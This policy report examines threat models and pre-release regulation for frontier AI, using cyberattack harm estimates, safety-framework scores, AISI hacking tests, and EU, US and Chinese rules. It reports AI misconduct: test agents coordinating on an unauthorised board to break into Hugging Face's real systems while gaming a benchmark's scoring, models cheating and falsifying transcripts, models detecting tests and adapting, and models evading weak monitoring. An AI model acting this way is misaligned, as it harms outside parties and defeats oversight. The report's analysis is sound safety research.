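| Attempts per group | 2 to 4 | $120 million to $240 million |
| Chance of success | 1.5% to 6% | $90 million to $360 million |
| Loss per success | $8 million to $12 million | $144 million to $216 million |

The result here depends most on the chance of success, with each percentage point changing it by $60 million a year. That chance is also hard to estimate because failed attacks rarely become public. Different input ranges could change which factor matters most, and the loss per success might matter more for attacks that occasionally cause enormous damage.

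The relevant figure for an embargo is the uplift, not the total. At an uplift of $56 million a year, a 60-day hold would by itself avoid about $9 million of harm. Any larger benefit would have to come from repairs that keep working after the release.

### Stating the uncertainty

Modellers therefore give each input a range and combine the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is, if the ranges were sensible.

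The ranges do not capture all the uncertainty. A threat model covers only the scenarios that somebody chose to include, so many current ones may be lower bounds on the total risk, according to Jackson and colleagues. A lower bound above the danger threshold supports holding the release, unless the analysts overestimated the risk from the scenarios they included. A lower bound below the threshold does not show that the release is safe.

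Expected harm is also an average, so it can hide a small chance of disaster. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

The results also go out of date quickly because attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different assumptions. If the models give different dollar estimates but all rank one safeguard as more beneficial than another, a developer can still act on the ranking.

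### A published model: ransomware against small companies

The nine models by Murray and colleagues use the four-part formula and are among the first systematic attempts to quantify AI-assisted cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues considered building an attack tree for a typical network but decided against it because data on particular networks is scarce and a tree needs too many estimates. They took the steps in their models from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 kinds of objective that attackers pursue during an intrusion.

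Their most detailed scenario concerns ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The attackers are groups of about ten people with around $1 million, and the victims are companies with 75 to 250 employees. The authors estimate that, without AI, 10 such groups would each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts would succeed, and each success would cause a loss of about $0.8 million, most of it recovery costs. Multiplying these figures gives a total loss of $102 million a year.

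Each of those inputs is itself built from other estimates. The figure of 10 groups comes from taking about 700 criminals and gangs who use rented ransomware and applying rough fractions for size, choice of victim and method. Its plausible range is 1 to 40. The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of success at nine steps, each between 50% and 90%. No step is a severe bottleneck, and most attempts fail because all nine steps must succeed. One estimate of the number of attempts came from dividing known successes by an assumed success rate of about 10%, so errors in the number of attempts and the success rate are connected.

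To estimate the effect of AI, they asked experts how each input would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. Each expert gave about 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and then revised them. This was too slow to repeat for every scenario, so they used a language model to simulate five kinds of expert for the other eight scenarios. They compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human ones by 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

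With the best AI of October 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. It fell for espionage by leading states and for ransomware against large companies. The paper gives two reasons for these falls. The simulated experts thought AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, and they gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages. The second reason is a flaw in the method, so it isn't evidence about crime. No single input drove the increase across all the scenarios, and the number of attempts was never the largest contributor.

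For ransomware against small companies, the simulated experts' estimates imply a 90% range from about $9 million to $1.75 billion a year, a factor of roughly 200. The most likely value, $103 million, is not comparable with the $102 million baseline, because it is the peak of a very lopsided distribution and the baseline is a simple product of best guesses. The small gap between them therefore doesn't measure AI's uplift. If AI could solve all the chosen tasks, the range would be $30 million to $2.9 billion. Human experts expected a much larger increase, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

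The authors advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the spread in those numbers alone is reason enough not to. They also assumed that attackers had the AI without effective safeguards and that defenders did not respond, and the AI is older than Mythos Preview. For now, a regulator could use such a model to see where experts disagree and which steps are worth testing, but not to decide whether a particular release should wait.

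### When the model itself is the threat

Established security methods describe human attackers and fit poorly when a model acts outside its instructions. Jackson and colleagues point out that nothing like ATT&CK exists for loss of control, and there are no past cases to use in estimating how often the worst outcomes occur.

The model's abilities, its tendencies when nobody is directing it, and its access to other systems replace the actor's skills, money and motives. The formula also needs new inputs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model carries out 10 million tasks a year with enough access to do damage, and that one in 100,000 leads to a harmful action that nobody authorised, for a total of 100 attempts. If monitoring and restricted permissions stop 95 of them and the other five cause $1 million of harm each, the yearly harm is $5 million. If the model can detect when monitoring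 is weak, so that the safeguards stop only half of the attempts, the yearly harm is $50 million.

In this example the answer depends heavily on how well the safeguards hold against the model itself, which is hard to test because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Copies of a model also share the same weights, so a failure in one may occur in thousands of others at the same time, and multiplying averages does not account for that possibility. This harm would not exist without the model, so the baseline is zero and all of the harm is uplift.

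Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little when no user has made one, so other safeguards matter too. Developers can limit the model's permissions, run it in an isolated environment and monitor its actions automatically. They also try to train it to keep appropriate goals when it works alone, but the Frontier Model Forum treats the reliability of such training as an open question.

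Misuse by outsiders mostly begins with release, but this kind of threat model also has to be ready earlier, before the developer's own staff start using the model.

### Why open weights need a separate analysis

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights cannot reuse the threat model for its paid service, because that threat model assumes safeguards that downloaders can remove. In the worked example, the safeguards would have no effect and the harm would return to $180 million, or rise to $225 million if the lack of accounts and monitoring attracted another 50 groups. Most attackers' technical skill also matters less than it may seem, because one capable person can alter the model and share the result with everyone else.

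The analysis has to cover a longer period. Since nobody can recall the weights, an uplift of $140 million a year continues until defences improve or attackers move on to something better, totalling $420 million over three years. Outsiders will also build new tools around the model in that time, so testing the model as released understates what it will be able to do.

The baseline also needs more care because it includes the open-weight models that people can already download. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's resistance to tampering. Zhang reports that the model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, but other open-weight models did about as well. The model added considerable danger compared with having no AI, but much less compared with what was already on the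 internet. OpenAI still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

A fair estimate also has to count how publication helps defenders, who may lower the chance of success for all attackers, including those who use other models. Zhang doubts that this will be enough in the short term, because defenders have to close every opening and an attacker needs only one. In the worked example, defenders would have to cut the chance of success from 3% to about 0.7% for publishing the weights to leave the world no worse off than without the model.

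## How reliable are the threat models made so far?

By late 2025, no company had put probabilities on the threat models in its safety framework, so nobody can grade them like weather forecasts. But we can check how complete they are and whether companies had described dangers that later appeared. Several companies described the right kinds of hacking ability well in advance, though without dates. They were much less prepared for what an AI model might do during its own tests.

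### How the safety frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They did the work at SaferAI, which also rates AI companies, and based the criteria on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups.

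| Group | Lowest score | Median | Highest score | Best practices of all twelve combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |

Risk modelling, which here means working out how a danger could lead to harm, is one of three parts of risk identification, so it counts for less than a quarter of the total. However, another group also includes a criterion on whether companies base their thresholds on risk modelling.

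Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. On risk modelling alone, Meta scored highest with 41%, followed by xAI with 31%, while the other ten scored between 4% and 29%. Meta had written scenarios for each catastrophe it wanted to prevent and listed abilities that would make them possible. xAI had split the making of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps, which was the only published risk model Stelling and colleagues found in any framework.

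The weaker frameworks used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds, and ten scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside the company, such as attackers becoming more capable. None scored above 10% for searching for kinds of danger that nobody had listed yet. Even OpenAI, which came second overall, defined severe harm (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) but not what probability of such harm it would accept. Cohere came last overall but scored highest for ranking harms by likelihood and severity.

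These scores measure what companies promise in one document. A company could score well with thresholds set far too high, or score badly while doing careful work in private. It could also break its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the test report it had promised in its framework. The scores depend on the choice of criteria too. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind here, but another scoring project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

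Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, after the scoring had closed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which used different criteria, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute also urged Anthropic to restore its earlier commitments to pause.

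### Hacking ability in April and December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a network called The Last Ones, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. AISI warned that the network had no active defenders or defensive software, so AISI could not tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

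AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's designers worked from a threat model, put the design through a security review and did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help.

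| | The Last Ones, April 2026 | Zero Energy, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defences | Weak, with no defensive software | Strong, with automated protection |
| People defending the network | None | None |
| Best result | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 attempts |
| Comparison | Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of 32 steps | GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt |

In the about seven months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, the best result went from occasional success on an easy network to complete success on a difficult one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

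*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several weaknesses in the December result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked one of the usual Windows protections. A mistake in the router settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Neither the threat modelling nor the review caught this mistake, which shows that such checks can miss errors in a test's setup.

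Tests that require a whole attack to succeed can also make progress look more sudden than it is. A model that succeeds at each step of a ten-step attack 80% of the time completes the whole attack about 11% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the attack about 82% of the time. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, uses a wider range of tasks and shows a large but less abrupt improvement. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on "Easy" tasks and from 17% to 39% on "Hard" ones. Neither model solved any "Elite" tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so human judgements of difficulty may be a poor guide to what a model will manage next.

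### Did the thresholds anticipate it?

Companies had described this ability in advance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists cyberattacks among the threats in ten of the twelve frameworks it compares. One of the outcomes in Meta's framework was the automated takeover of a company network that follows best security practice, which is close to a description of Zero Energy. OpenAI's highest threshold, Critical, covers a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It later rated both Astra models Critical, and AISI's results support that rating.

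At least one warning came 13 months before Mythos Preview. Google reported in March 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an internal alert level for hacking ability (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*).

The timing was much harder to predict, even for specialists. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which raises growth over a year from about 2.8 times to about 5.9 times. Newer models then beat the revised trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer"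 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

This kind of error matters a great deal for an embargo. A regulator can use a threshold that correctly describes a danger to decide what to test for, but also needs to know how soon other developers will reach it. AISI's estimates of the pace nearly doubled in three months.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

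In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) on a hacking test called ExploitGym when the agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

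Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used the board. Around 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, and their main aim seems to have been to find out how ExploitGym calculated its scores. No criminal had asked the agents to attack anyone. The incident also shows that a model can harm an outside company before the public is using it.

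The threat models covered parts of this. Under its framework, OpenAI watched for models that act alone for long periods or undermine safeguards. Google DeepMind had a category for misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend, and Naver and xAI named loss of control. But no category in METR's comparison specifically concerns agents attacking an outside organisation during a test. The planned responses were also underdeveloped. Google DeepMind called its misalignment thresholds "exploratory". In the study by Stelling and colleagues, the median company scored 6% for measures against loss of control.

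OpenAI's rules also required full safeguards too late to prevent this kind of harm. A model at the High level needed safeguards against severe harm before deployment, but only security controls during development. Only a model at the Critical level needed full safeguards during development. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, but Astra had no part in the break-in, so waiting for a model that capable would have been too late.

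More than half of the agents on the board joined in, so many agents failed together. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the case a major warning, despite already specialising in such risks.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI's own agents also took sustained action against real people during a hacking test, and describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It then paused its riskiest tests, tightened access and added live monitoring, and resumed most testing by October. A law that requires more testing before release would therefore also have to require safe places to do it. However, a tightly confined model may appear less capable than it is because it lacks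 an attacker's usual tools.

### What tests can miss

Even a well-confined test may not reveal everything a model can do. Mythos Preview was still improving in April when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Zorz notes that better supporting software or a human guide might also have improved the December results. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on how they explain their methods for drawing out a model's full ability, and gave OpenAI 90% and five companies zero.

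Scores can also be too high. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. A model that cheats may lack the skill the test was meant to measure, although its willingness to cheat is also a risk. The investigators at OpenAI had a related problem, because 7% of the transcripts they examined contained falsified material. Evaluators have to read what the model did and compare it with other records instead of relying on the final score.

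Models also increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). A model that detects a test may tailor its answers to what the evaluators appear to want.

A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour, and a model that is equally suspicious in ordinary use cannot distinguish that use from a test. Suspicion also undermines tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. A model that breaks into a network has the skill to do so whether or not it thinks the network is real, but good behaviour during a suspected test is much weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. More realistic tests help, as does monitoring during internal use, which OpenAI already does. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder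 to monitor* (2026) reports signs, from pre-deployment tests, that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Uplift, meaning how much a model would help a human attacker, is a different problem because experts can agree on a test result and still disagree about how much harm it implies. In the ransomware model by Murray and colleagues, for example, the highest estimate was about 200 times the lowest. AISI's December test does not settle such disputes because it did not measure uplift.

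Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. For biological weapons, OpenAI compared a novice using its model with one using the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline was a world without generative AI. Anthropic compared its model with other available tools, so its baseline rises whenever a competitor releases something stronger. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and stay below another's, even if everyone accepted the same evidence. A company can also change its threshold, as Anthropic (2026) did in May 2026 when it revised the one for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

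### Premature, or overdue?

One could argue from this record that governments should wait before requiring threat models by law. If specialists cannot estimate uplift to within a factor of ten, a legal duty may produce long documents with false precision, which may lead a regulator to delay safe models or approve dangerous ones. Cohere made a version of this argument when it left autonomous AI out of its framework, saying that studies of the risk often lacked clear threat models or well-developed methods. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. In risk analysis, a company that copied every competitor's best practice would still score only 39%, so the law would partly demand methods that no company has shown.

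The opposite reading is that companies have had little reason to do better. Newman and colleagues argue that firms selling a product should not alone decide what is safe enough, and point out that regulators do not allow this for food or medicines. The scores give this view some support. In governance, a company that combined the best existing practices would score 75%, but the median company scored 20%. Companies could immediately adopt many of the missing practices, such as naming an executive responsible for risk, without any scientific advance.

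Voluntary promises have also weakened. Anthropic retreated on pausing, and xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* defends Anthropic's revision, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. That is reasonable for a single company under competitive pressure, but it also supports a rule that binds its competitors.

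The evidence for requiring companies to make threat models is stronger than the evidence for basing release decisions on their numbers. Companies published fuller frameworks before the legal deadlines, which suggests that regulation can change what they write, though other pressures may have contributed and fuller documents are not necessarily more accurate. Much depends on what the duty requires, because a company that risks a fine only for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less.

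A more useful rule would make companies predict when their models will reach each threshold, and with what probability, so that others could later check the predictions. Google came close in 2025, when it wrote that it was "possible" that revisions to Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview would reach its critical level for hacking "in the next few months". But without a probability, that prediction is almost impossible to prove wrong.

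## What does the law already require before release?

Under the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company sorts large-scale risks into tiers and estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to justify it.

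Of the rules that apply to frontier developers, this code comes closest to requiring a full threat model. California and New York mainly make companies publish a safety policy and follow it. China checks models before launch, but mostly for other dangers. No US federal law requires a threat model.

| | EU code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | China, 2023 measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
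| Who is covered | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same developers, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Public services in mainland China that could influence public opinion |
| Full threat model? | Nearly: scenarios, risk modelling and a risk estimate | No: the company describes its own method | No: the same, "in detail" | No: a security assessment, mostly of content |
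| Ready before release? | Yes | A summary, by the day of release | A summary, by the day of release | Yes |
| Who checks it? | The company, usually with outside evaluators; the EU's AI Office receives the results | Nobody has to before release | Nobody has to before release | The internet regulator |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |

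The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The EU code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to comply. Signing the code does not prove compliance, and a company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act in another way. Meta refused in 2025, although it scored best on risk modelling in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues.

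A signatory has to settle its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before putting that model on the market. The AI Office, the Commission's department for such models, gets an unredacted copy within five business days. Before release the company also has to work through four steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks from the model, starting from a list that includes hacking, weapons and loss of control.
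2. For each risk, it writes scenarios, tests the model, models how the harm could happen and estimates the risk.
3. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has already written down.
4. If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again at step 1.

A company that follows these steps can release the model only after judging the risk acceptable, so the code already contains a kind of self-imposed embargo. The embargo has no time limit, and the company writes and applies the criteria.

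The code is also vague about how thorough threat modelling must be. The number of scenarios and their level of detail only have to be "appropriate", and companies can choose how to describe attackers. The code requires state-of-the-art methods, but the low scores Stelling and colleagues gave suggest that the state of the art is weak.

Outside evaluators normally take part in the testing. The code makes exceptions for a model that closely resembles one already shown to be safe, and for a company that searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The AI Office normally receives a report on the model by the time the model goes on sale, which gives officials little chance to question the analysis before release. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company for breaking the Act or supplying misleading information, a power it lacked during the code's first year.

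### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a short notice by the day of release, covering matters such as supported languages and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they set danger thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors, protect unreleased weights and manage risks from internal use. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

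Nothing in this list requires a company to say who might attack, by what steps, or with what probability. But a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so skipping a threat model is a violation only if the framework promises one for each release.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duty further. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of these things:

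- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

Attacks by the ransomware gangs that Murray and colleagues modelled fall outside this definition, both because people direct them and because each does far less than $1 billion of damage. A company could therefore leave out the most common kind of AI-assisted crime and still comply.

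Incident reporting has a similar gap. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if somebody is in imminent danger. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls can also count, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. It is debatable whether the break-in at Hugging Face qualifies.

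SB 53's fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company that has just reached the $500 million threshold, and 0.002% for one with $50 billion in revenue. The EU's 3% fine would cost the larger company up to $1.5 billion. Developers below the revenue threshold have duties under SB 53 but are not subject to its fines.

New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act repeats most of the text of California's law, including its definition of catastrophic risk. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

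Large developers must file a disclosure statement with that office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The statement contains only names, addresses, major owners and contacts, although the requirement resembles a licence. The office's power to make further rules may matter more. It can consider new reporting requirements, including one that companies send it their frameworks, and it might also use this power to ask for threat models.

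### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. According to the report, some dangers that had been hypothetical were documented in the year after California's law passed, including models breaking into outside databases. The law inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

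California's system still relies more on trusting companies than on checking them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the state needs to strengthen how it evaluates models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also see some basic questions as unresolved, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework should be. Some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports, so they know the system well but are not entirely independent of it. Outsiders cannot yet count the incidents because the first public summary is not due until January 2027.

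The state's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack makes more concrete, though contested, claims. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the complaint is right, the larger number emerged only through an investigation.

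The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on any of these allegations. The complaint's first page lists two legal grounds, public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation. Both are much older than SB 53, so the state did not need a frontier AI law to sue. SB 53 may still apply in the case, since breaking another statute can count as unfair competition.

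### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, work more like a licensing system. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a provider must complete a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, the provider waits to launch until officials accept the filing.

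The accompanying technical requirements, published in 2024, list 31 risks in five groups and call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The groups include political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. A model could pass by refusing to discuss forbidden subjects and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. A separate 2025 framework does discuss weapons and loss of control, but it is not binding.

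The measures also exclude models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. China has an official check before release, which the American states lack, but it covers mostly different harms. If the Chinese government wanted to require threat models, adding them to the existing filing might be easier than building a new system.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

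1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

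The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

It also had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They then agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees is weaker, as companies "will aim" to have them meet by the same day, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

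Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord sets no date for the auditors' work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release a model in January and receive the first findings in the summer without breaking the accord. The auditor judges whether the controls work, which is a narrower task than judging whether a particular model is safe to release. The findings go to the board, with no stated duty to publish them or show them to the government.

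The short deadline may also affect the quality of the audits, since the six companies had 28 days from the December meeting to find auditors. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits, but only from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The legislature dropped the requirement from the final law. Still, an inexperienced auditor who learns on the job is probably better than none, and the accord does cover risks during training, where much of the trouble in 2026 began.

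### What a working mandate would add

None of these rules requires a developer to show a complete threat model to a qualified outsider with enough time to question it before release. Such a mandate would need several parts, and existing laws already contain elements of most of them.

Computing power is a convenient trigger for legal requirements because developers can calculate it in advance, but it measures how much computation went into a model rather than how dangerous the model is. If a company learns to train an equally capable model with less computing power, that model can fall below the threshold. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards the total, but has no provision for counting the computing power used to train another model whose answers the new one learned from. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

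Sexton would use capability as well as training scale to decide which models are covered. One way is to set a fairly low compute threshold, run a short set of standard tests on every model above it, and require a full threat model only for those that come near a danger threshold. The first version of the threat model should be due before the riskiest internal tests. SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it, and the Hugging Face attack happened before that point.

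The document's minimum content could be a safety case, which ARI defines as a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Aviation and energy regulators have long worked with safety cases. Each contains a claim, the evidence for it, and the assumptions and doubts that remain. The threat model describes how harm could happen, and the safety case gives the argument that the remaining danger is acceptable for this release.

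In the invented ransomware example from earlier, safeguards removed 70% of the rise in attackers' success and left an uplift of $56 million a year. Suppose the regulator accepts an uplift of up to $60 million a year. The company claims that selling access through its own servers stays below that limit. Its evidence is its safeguard tests, and a central assumption is that the safeguards remove 70% of the rise. If they removed only 60%, attackers would succeed 1.8% of the time, yearly harm would be $108 million and the uplift would be $68 million, so the claim would fail. Stating the assumption shows readers which test to repeat. Publishing the weights would need a separate safety case.

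At a minimum, then, the law would require developers to report the harms they considered, who might cause them and by what steps, the baseline for comparison, an estimate with its range, and the assumptions that would change the decision if they were wrong. Expert estimates of uplift still differ so much that the range would often be very wide. Regulators should want to see that range and should not treat the middle of it as a fact.

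ARI also concedes that safety cases govern only a developer's decisions, and that dangerous capabilities can spread through published research or copying without any such decision.

Someone independent of the company has to read the whole document, ask questions and repeat some of the tests. In the United States the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models that companies submit voluntarily. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and calls for at least $100 million a year. The present budget comes to $2.5 million for each of the six companies that signed the accord, to cover every model and every danger. The UK's AI Security Institute took five months to build the Zero Energy test alone. Legally requiring companies to submit threat models to a body of CAISI's current size would probably create a queue.

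Licensed private auditors could add capacity, though they would find it harder than a government agency to get classified information about attackers. New York's law charges large developers a share of the new office's costs. A regulator could collect a similar levy and use it to pay auditors that it chooses itself, which would make them less financially dependent on the companies and prevent a company from choosing a lenient one.

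Whether the reader should also be able to stop a release is a separate matter, which Congress is still debating.

A good threat model for a biological weapon identifies the step where most attempts fail and explains how an AI model might help with it, so publishing it in full would be reckless. SB 53 allows a company to redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or the public, but the company must describe the kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the full text for five years. The EU code gives the AI Office access to a company's unredacted framework.

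A mandate could combine these approaches. The public would get the claim, the conclusion and the reasons for any redactions, while the reader would get everything except perhaps a few details reserved for people with security clearance. Companies should not decide alone what counts as a secret, because they could use redactions to hide weak arguments.

**Updates after release.** Signatories of the EU code must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner after a serious incident, a near miss or a change that weakens their safeguards. California requires a yearly review and gives companies 30 days to publish and justify any important change. A yearly review is too slow for abilities that grow as fast as hacking has, so most updates should happen when someone finds a new way around the safeguards, a new tool extends the model's abilities, or the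 company plans to publish the weights.

### Would it become paperwork?

A company can write two hundred pages without learning anything about its model. Vague wording can also let it avoid keeping its own promises. ARI gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which reached the "high" level for hacking risk in the company's own framework. OpenAI allegedly released the model without certain safeguards that some critics argued the framework required. The framework's ambiguous wording made that argument possible.

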